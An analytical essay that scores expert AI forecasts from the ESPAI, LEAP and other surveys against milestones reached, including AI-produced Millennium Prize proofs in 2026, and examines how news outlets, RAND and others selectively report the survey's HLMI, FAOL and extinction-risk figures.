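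## How the different summaries compare with what has happened

Machines can't yet do every task or every job, so nobody can score the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. But ESPAI also asks about dozens of narrower milestones, such as winning at poker or solving a famous mathematical problem, and AI has now reached many of them. The dates when it reached them give some evidence about which answer format and which average produce the most accurate forecasts.

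### What an early arrival shows

A mean curve usually gives a higher probability for early dates than a median curve does, so the mean looks more accurate when a milestone arrives early. The fixed-probabilities format also looks more accurate in that case, because respondents supply the years and tend to give earlier dates.

A single milestone is weak evidence about whether the mean or the median is the better forecast. For the five invented experts whose answers illustrated the basic statistics, the mean probability within ten years was 15% and the median was 5%. If the milestone arrives by then, the outcome favors the mean by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the outcome favors the median by only 95 to 85. Ten independent milestones with the same forecasts would provide stronger evidence. If exactly two arrived within ten years, the result would favor the mean by almost 4 to 1, and if none did, it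 would favor the median by 3 to 1.

Real milestones aren't independent. Suppose all ten depend on the same advance in AI, so they arrive together or not at all. Ten early arrivals would then favor the mean by 3 to 1, the same as a single early arrival would. An analyst who treated them as independent would multiply ten factors of three and get odds of about 59,000 to 1. Many ESPAI tasks are related in this way, since better language models improve essays, translation, simple code and answers to factual questions at once.

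Lists of milestones that AI has reached are also misleading on their own. If researchers expected a milestone in 2035, then by 2026 it could have arrived early but not late. A fair score has to include the milestones that researchers expected by now but AI hasn't reached.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged which of 32 tasks from the first ESPAI round had become feasible by February 2023. ESPAI calls a task feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore took the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and allowed one more year for a public demonstration. He used the median answers from respondents who supplied years.

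By his count, AI could do ten of the tasks, and the forecasts implied about nine. Grouping his table by forecast date shows that researchers were better at predicting how many tasks AI would be able to do than the order in which it would become able to do them.

| Median time to an even chance, from 2016 | Tasks | Feasible by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 |
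| 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| 20 to 50 years | 4 | 0 |

The six tasks that AI achieved early included transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. The four late tasks were folding laundry and three kinds of video game. Some of the late tasks may have been feasible but not demonstrated, because few labs have much reason to work on tasks such as mastering new levels of Angry Birds. Levermore gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for his count of ten. One of his debatable judgments, made about three months after the release of ChatGPT, was that AI could not yet write a high-scoring high-school essay.

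He summarized the forecasts with a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the task was feasible and 0 if not:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Levermore rounded every forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Six of the tasks at 10% had arrived, as had the one at 90%, so the score is

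(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Another version of his post gives 0.19, but his table of tasks produces 0.21. He found that the score would have been worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, if all the researchers' dates had been 1.5 times nearer or further away. He concluded that the researchers had done "a fairly good job".

That conclusion is a little generous. Someone who knew only that AI would achieve about nine of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier therefore barely improved the score, though this is partly because Levermore's rounding pushed many forecasts down to 10%.

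Levermore couldn't score the fixed-years format because its first deadline was ten years after the survey. That deadline passed in the summer of 2026, so analysts can now compare the two formats on the same outcomes. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, respondents who supplied years gave a median of ten years for an even chance, while those who supplied probabilities gave 27.5% within ten years. Across many such tasks, a forecast of 50% would score better than one of 27.5% if AI achieved more than about 39% of the tasks within ten years. By February 2023, more than three years before the deadline, AI had achieved six of the 15 tasks with a ten-year median, or 40%.

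This modestly supports the format that gave earlier dates, but the song is not a typical case. When Levermore sampled ten tasks, the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two. Outcomes can show which format is more accurate only on tasks where the two formats' forecasts differ.

### A task that researchers placed after 2047

In 2023 AI Impacts added a much harder milestone, in which an AI system gets a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and has to "solve one without more input from humans". The question's main example is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

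Grace and colleagues plot the forecast for this milestone but don't give the year. In their chart it comes just after HLMI, whose 50% year was 2047, and last of the 39 narrow tasks. So researchers expected machines to beat people at every task slightly before machines could solve one famous problem alone.

OpenAI announced such a solution on September 8, 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model spent 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning part of a fluid can reach infinite speed. Another model then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

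On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was the second Millennium problem to be solved. Alpöge had worked with the company's model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code compiles and proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

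The Riemann proof is the more famous result, but it doesn't meet ESPAI's terms because it involved a great deal of "more input from humans". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of expert-guided work with Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

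The Navier-Stokes proof fits much better, because people chose the problem and started the agents, which then worked by themselves. The agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but human mathematicians build on published work too. More seriously, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's unpublished work. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denying that the company had used "their prompt or proofs". If that denial is right, AI reached the milestone at least 21 years before the survey's 50% year.

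Two older ESPAI milestones in mathematics have followed a similar pattern. The 2016 dates below are medians from respondents who gave years, while the 2023 dates come from mean curves that pool both question formats.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for young mathematicians | 2051 | 2033 or earlier | 2026 at the latest |
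| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Between 2042 and 2047 | Perhaps 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem alone | Not asked | After 2047 | September 2026 |

The date for the Putnam is the latest possible one, assuming that a lab able to settle Navier-Stokes could also match the best students. The theorem milestone is harder to judge. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new results, most of which took a single prompt, according to Torres. But the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and answering questions that people have already posed doesn't show that it can.

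These early arrivals favor the mean over the median, because a median curve would probably have given them even less chance. All three happened because AI became very good at mathematical proof, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They were also not an enormous surprise. The HLMI curve, which has nearly the same 50% year as the open-problem milestone, reaches 10% in 2027. If the two curves have similar shapes, the 2023 forecast put the chance of a solution by now at roughly one in ten.

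### The same proofs under LEAP's rules

LEAP asked a similar question in 2025 that required less of AI but stricter proof that the event had happened. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium problems, or to "substantially assist" people in doing so, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% among experts for 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives 2030 medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave higher estimates of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

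A solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes it. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | LEAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | Solves the problem alone | Solves it or substantially assists |
| When it counts | When a leading lab could do it within a year | When the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution |
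| Navier-Stokes proof | Meets the terms, if OpenAI's account is right | Too recent |
| Riemann proof | Fails, because an expert guided it | Too recent, and has no conventional paper yet |

Because of the two-year wait, a proof from the autumn of 2026 can't count by the end of 2027. Mayland noticed the rule and gave 2% for that date. Someone who thought AI would never produce such a proof could also have given 2% and will get the same excellent score. The 2030 question is still open. The institute took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, and a similar delay for Navier-Stokes would last until 2033. In that case, a forecaster who gave 2030 a high probability because they correctly expected AI to solve the problem by then would lose points.

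To meet the "substantially assist" standard, an AI's contribution must be one that five specialists agree was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof seems likely to qualify. The last condition could be harder to meet if a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, turns out to be correct, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release.

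The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that even after the first solution, LEAP's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Forecasts one to three years ahead

Shorter-term forecasts avoid some of these difficulties, because a benchmark score is easier to verify than the arrival of a vaguely defined ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more.

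| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability for the result reached | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuaLITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Language models drove the progress on all three benchmarks, so the results, like the ESPAI milestones, are not independent of each other. They still show that a strong record in forecasting other subjects was not enough to predict AI progress well.

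The volunteers who forecast AI progress in 2025 came much closer on benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the year-end results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
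| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Three of the starting values include OpenAI's o3 model, whose results appeared while the survey was open, so some participants saw lower starting values. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even a threefold rise from the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

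The accuracy of these benchmark forecasts gives little support to the volunteers' median HLMI date of 2030. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as the others; their slight advantage was not statistically significant. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks high scores mean machines are close to replacing workers.

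### Why the long-range forecasts remain untested

Because of the same disagreement, the milestones can't show whether HLMI's 2047 or FAOL's 2116 is the better forecast. Nearly all the milestones analysts have scored so far are well-defined tasks with a clear measure of success. If respondents give late dates for occupations because jobs involve much more than such tasks, rapid progress on the tasks is compatible with both dates. In the Riemann proof, for example, Claude contributed to one of the hardest tasks in mathematics while a mathematician directed the work.

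Waiting is likely to provide only weak evidence about which curve is more accurate. Suppose the two questions describe the same event, and machines still can't do all human work in 2031. The HLMI curve gave that outcome an 80% chance and the FAOL curve gave it at least 90%, so the outcome would favor FAOL by no more than 5 to 4. If machines still couldn't do all human work by 2047, the evidence would favor FAOL by less than 2 to 1. If they could do it before 2031, that would favor HLMI by at least 2 to 1, but the forecast would then be of little use.

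Extinction estimates are even harder to test. If humanity survives the century, that will be almost no evidence for the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament over the AI experts' 3%, because the two estimates put the chance of avoiding extinction at 99.62% and 97%. The experts' better forecasts on the three benchmarks are a reason to trust them more about how fast AI will improve, but none of the 38 scored answers could show who is right about whether people can keep control of much more capable systems.

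## Which number gets reported, and why

People who cite a date for human-level AI from the 2023 survey usually give the earlier of its two. Adamczewski made the only count, checking the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven of them gave a date. Six gave only the earlier date, for machines that can do every task (HLMI), one gave both dates, and none gave only the later date, for machines that can do every occupation (FAOL). Of the other 13 papers, eleven gave none of the survey's numbers, one gave only the extinction risk, and one gave forecasts for two narrow tasks.

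Adamczewski calls this a "brief investigation", and its count of seven papers is decent evidence that authors prefer HLMI, but not of how strongly. If the choice in each of the six papers with a single date had been a coin toss, the chance of all six giving HLMI would have been 1 in 64. But even if a third of all papers with a date gave only FAOL, a random sample of seven would miss them about 6% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, since Google Scholar ranks its results and authors copy figures from one another.

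### From dates in 2017 to extinction in 2024

News headlines provide a larger sample. Katja Grace's website has a page called *Media*, which lists coverage of each survey round. It includes 23 headlines from 2017 about the 2016 round, a small part of the 137 news stories that the tracking service Altmetric recorded. Nine of the 23 gave a date for human-level AI:

- Six gave only the date for tasks, as either 2060 or "45 years".
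- The Register gave only the date for jobs.
- The Daily Mail gave both.
- TechRepublic gave the date for tasks but applied it to jobs.

None of the 23 mentioned the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, although the median was already 5% in that round.

Five of the nine headlines about the 2023 round, from Business Insider, New Scientist, Semafor, Gizmodo and Nature Briefing, gave a 5% chance of extinction. Only VentureBeat's gave a timeline, rounding HLMI's 2047 to "20 years", and none mentioned 2116.

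Grace also lists 16 items that used the 2022 round, and none has a survey figure in its title. Judging by the titles, many were essays and reports about the dangers of AI or how to govern it, which used the survey as supporting evidence rather than reporting it as news.

Some stories gave other figures below the headline. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* describes coverage of the first round outlet by outlet. In January 2024, Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* were typical of the first reports on the 2023 round. Later that month, Henshall's *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024) in TIME compared several kinds of forecast.

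| Survey | Outlet | Figure in the headline | Lower down | Missing from the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Newsweek, 2017 | Everything by 2060 | Dates for narrower tasks | That 2060 was only an even chance, and the date for jobs |
| 2016 | New Scientist, 2017 | Everything by 2060 | 5% chance of catastrophe | The same |
| 2016 | The Register, 2017 | Jobs within 120 years | How widely the estimates varied | The date for tasks |
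| 2016 | TechRepublic, 2017 | 50% chance for every job in 45 years | 122 years for automating all jobs | That the 45 years came from the question about tasks |
| 2022 | New York Times, March 2023 | None | Half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment | Any survey result |
| 2023 | Semafor, January 2024 | 5% chance of wiping out humanity | 58% agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe | Both dates |
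| 2023 | Washington Examiner, 4 January 2024 | 5% or greater risk of extinction | A majority of respondents held this view | Both dates |
| 2023 | TIME (Henshall), 19 January 2024 | None | 2047 for an even chance, 2027 for 10%, and the 5% risk | Any survey result |
| LEAP | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI by 2050 | 80% chance that a majority of the panel agrees this century | That 2050 assumes they do |

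Semafor's article doesn't give either date for human-level AI, and Henshall's leaves out 2116. The LEAP entry is a heading from the institute's own post, so the condition attached to a number can be dropped before any journalist sees it.

Several outlets also misreported the risk figures. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The Washington Examiner included "or greater", but Semafor wrote that a majority thought the chance was 5%. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* put the share at 48% of participants, which is the share who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Gizmodo correctly called that group optimists, but reported that about half of them gave a "non-zero" chance of extinction, when that half had given at least 5%. IT Brew (2024) called 5% the average, although the mean was 9%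 or 16%, depending on the question.

These mistakes all make the researchers sound less worried than they were, so a wish to alarm readers can't explain them. But many outlets did overstate the result by reducing "extremely bad" or "extinction or disempowerment" to extinction alone.

Reporters mixed up the dates too. Allwork.Space (2024), a news site about work, put 2116 in its headline but described it as the forecast for high-level machine intelligence. The survey's forecast for that was 69 years earlier.

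### A policy report and an advocacy page

Policy writers have more room than headline writers to report more than one date. The summary of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND in April 2026, says the survey "puts the median at 2047" for HLMI and gives 2116 for full automation of labor in the next sentence. A footnote adds that the two dates are 69 years apart, and that framing effects can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, the answer format alone moved the HLMI estimate by 17 years.

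RAND's summary is much fuller than the news coverage, but it makes a more serious mistake than calling 2047 a median. It says that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", whereas the survey told respondents the opposite: "Think feasibility, not adoption." RAND's explanation makes the gap look natural, because deployment usually takes longer than invention. The survey's team can't account for the gap, and a reader who knew that would have more reason to doubt 2047.

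RAND says that language models did most of the drafting and that human researchers checked the facts. People also make the same mistake when they write without a language model. Grace and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents had made it, and TechRepublic may have made it in 2017. According to AI Impacts, TechRepublic's article listed 45 years for AI to exceed human ability at all jobs and 122 years for AI to automate them.

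Advocates can choose which survey round to cite as well as which statistic. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accurately reports that 48% of respondents in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 round, nearly five times as many people answered the same question, and the share was 38%. The page also quotes a 2024 statement by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, so it could probably have cited the 2023 round, but the 2022 figure may just be an old one that was never updated.

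### Why the date for tasks is more popular

There seems to be no study of why reporters and researchers choose one of these numbers over another. The reasons below are hypotheses, and the coverage fits some better than others.

The abstracts for both the 2016 and 2023 rounds give a date for HLMI, which concerns tasks, before one for FAOL, which concerns occupations. Anyone who takes the first date for human-level AI will therefore take HLMI's. But both abstracts give dates for narrower milestones before either of these. Grace and colleagues began their 2016 results with translating languages by 2024 and writing high-school essays by 2026, yet only ZDNet's headline, out of 23, led with such dates. The order may help explain why HLMI's date is reported more often than FAOL's, but coming first is clearly not enough to put a date in the headline. Because both papers used the same order, AI Impacts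 could learn more about its effect by putting FAOL before HLMI in its next abstract.

HLMI also resembles the familiar idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Henshall defines AGI as a system that can do any task a human can, reports the HLMI forecast by name, and later calls it the experts' forecast for AGI. RAND describes HLMI as related to its own definition of AGI, "though not identical". For readers who want a date for AGI, HLMI is the closest match in the survey.

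If writers choose the number that fits their topic, those writing about employment should prefer FAOL, and there are a few signs that they do. The Register and Allwork.Space both wrote headlines about jobs and used the FAOL date. Two articles on the World Economic Forum's website, from June and July 2017, also fit the pattern. *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* opened with a horizon of 50 years, while *This is when a robot is going to take your job* gave 120 years for all jobs before giving 45 years for all tasks. HuffPost is an exception. It reported 2060 for all tasks, then asked whether companies would need no human employees in about 40 years. It answered "Probably not", which the survey's FAOL date also implied.

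A nearer date may be bigger news. The Daily Mail wrote of "just 45 years", and VentureBeat's rounding brought 2047 about three years closer. But nearness doesn't seem to have mattered most, because none of the nine headlines led with the 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, which was only three years away when the 2023 results appeared. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date moved 13, but none of the nine led with the larger change either.

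Lack of space explains some choices more directly. Government Technology presented the 2016 result as a question with a one-line answer, "in about 45 years", which left no room for two dates. Henshall compares three dates for an even chance: 2033 from a model by the research group Epoch AI, 2047 from the experts and 2070 from superforecasters. Including FAOL would have meant showing the experts twice, 69 years apart, when the comparison spans only 37 years. It would also have conflicted with a subheading that calls the superforecasters skeptical, because the experts' FAOL date, 2116, is 46 years later than the superforecasters' date.

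The three dates weren't very comparable. Epoch AI's model was about AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and the superforecasters were predicting when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Comparing forecasts from different sources requires one number from each, and HLMI's is the easiest to compare with the others. That could also be why researchers cite it, though the titles in Adamczewski's list aren't enough to tell.

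### How 5% became the headline

In the abstract, Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Reporters writing the extinction headlines instead used the 5% median, which is in the body of the paper but not in the abstract, so the order of the abstract can't explain their choice.

The 5% figure probably gets reported partly because it is simple. Most people can picture a one in 20 chance, while "between 38% and 51% gave at least 10%" requires readers to keep two kinds of percentage apart. But simplicity alone can't explain the change in coverage, because the median was also 5% in 2016, when no headline on Grace's list used it. New Scientist and Business Insider covered both rounds. In 2017 both wrote headlines about machines beating humans at everything, and in 2024 both led with 5%.

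The public debate about AI probably explains the change in coverage. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 round followed the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters about AI safety, so extinction was already a news topic by 2024. Reporters don't seem to have thought the figure was any higher than before. In 2017, according to AI Impacts, outlets usually described the 5% as low, and the Daily Mail treated it as fairly good news. In 2024, Business Insider still wrote of "only" a 5% chance, and IT Brew began with "Phew".

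Some outlets probably also copied the 5% figure from others. The caption on The Independent's video matches New Scientist's headline word for word. If one outlet chose 5% and the others followed, the five headlines reflect fewer than five separate decisions.

AI Impacts now uses the figure in the same way. In its methods FAQ, it calls the 5% median "the headline result", although that figure is not in the abstract.

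Some articles on AI risk instead give odds estimated by well-known people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Hinton. All of these are above the survey's median. The article gives no figure for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A list of odds can't easily represent people who won't name a figure, some of whom may decline because they think the risk is tiny. Hinton gave a number while telling CNN that all such estimates are wild guesses.

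### Choosing the later or more cautious number

People who doubt that advanced AI is close can be just as selective. In one forum post, a user quoted Adamczewski's merged result, a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and offered a $10,000 bet to people who expected AI much sooner. An automatic summary below the post described these timelines as longer than people usually report.

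The merged curve gives a later headline date only because people usually report HLMI. Its 50% year of 2073 is 26 years later than HLMI's but 43 years earlier than the published date for FAOL. Its 80% year is earlier than the 80% years for both. Someone who wanted to argue for shorter timelines could quote the same curve and say that a reanalysis had moved the 80% date for HLMI from 2110 to 2103.

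The choice of curve hardly mattered for the bet, which was on whether superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of 2028. Anyone who accepted a 50% chance by 2047 would still have expected no superintelligence by the 2028 deadline.

A reader of the post cited yet another figure, writing that at least a quarter of the experts were certain of full automation by 2103 and so didn't seem like real experts. But the survey never asked about 2103. The 100% figure comes from the fitted curves and may be rounded, so it doesn't show that a quarter of respondents claimed to be certain.

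A dispute over LEAP was more about how a forecast was described than about the date it gave. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those made by superforecasters in 2024. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat this benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

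Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word. The full report included a passage, missing from the blog post, on why forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many superforecasters had given an early date partly because they thought the test favored machines:

- Many questions are about weather, sports or financial data, where access to data helps more than judgment.
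- The AI systems answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.
- The organizers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck.

Good Judgment is right that an early date on this test is not the same as confidence in AI, since a person can expect a machine to pass next year because the test is easy. But the blog post did say that people debated the significance of the achievement, so it shortened the caveat rather than hiding it. The superforecasters' date was also the earliest of the three. Good Judgment has its own interest here, since it provides clients with forecasts from human superforecasters. Its article emphasizes the questions based on prediction markets, where it says superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system at the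 time.

### One merged date or two separate ones

Adamczewski thinks that publishing separate dates for tasks and occupations makes selective quotation easier, because most people will remember only one result in any case and can pick the one that suits their preconceptions. He would publish the merged result, stated as a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He asks writers not to reduce this to the year in which the chance reaches 50%. If they have very little space, he suggests they say that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

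The January 2024 headlines support his premise, since reporters gave a single number for the risk even though Grace and colleagues had offered a range. But a merged date would change little about those headlines, because most of them were about extinction and his proposal covers only the timing questions.

His short version could also lead a planner who remembers only the range to overlook the chance of an early arrival. The years from 2048 to 2103 contain 60% of the probability on the merged curve, which leaves a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible before 2048. The start of the range is also less secure than his sentence suggests, because it depends on using the median. A merged mean curve would reach 20% in roughly 2036.

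Grace and colleagues report the two dates separately. Their journal paper came out in 2025, the year after Adamczewski's report, and still gives 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts does host his report on its website, though, and he says it plans to use his code for future rounds.

A merged date makes sense only if the two questions are different wordings of the same question. If they aren't, the merged date answers a question that respondents were never asked, and an employer who wanted to know when machines could do every job would get a date 43 years earlier than the one respondents gave. The phrase "all tasks or occupations", which Adamczewski recommends, is also ambiguous. It could mean whichever comes first, in which case the merged date would be too late.

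As a compromise, AI Impacts could follow the abstract's sentence about risk, which begins "Depending on how we asked", and report an even chance by 2047 or 2116, depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. That sentence would be about as short as Adamczewski's, and it wouldn't assume that the two questions describe the same event. Some reporters would still drop 2116, just as they dropped the range for the risk. Those who kept the whole sentence would show readers that a change of wording moves the date by 69 years, which a merged figure hides.
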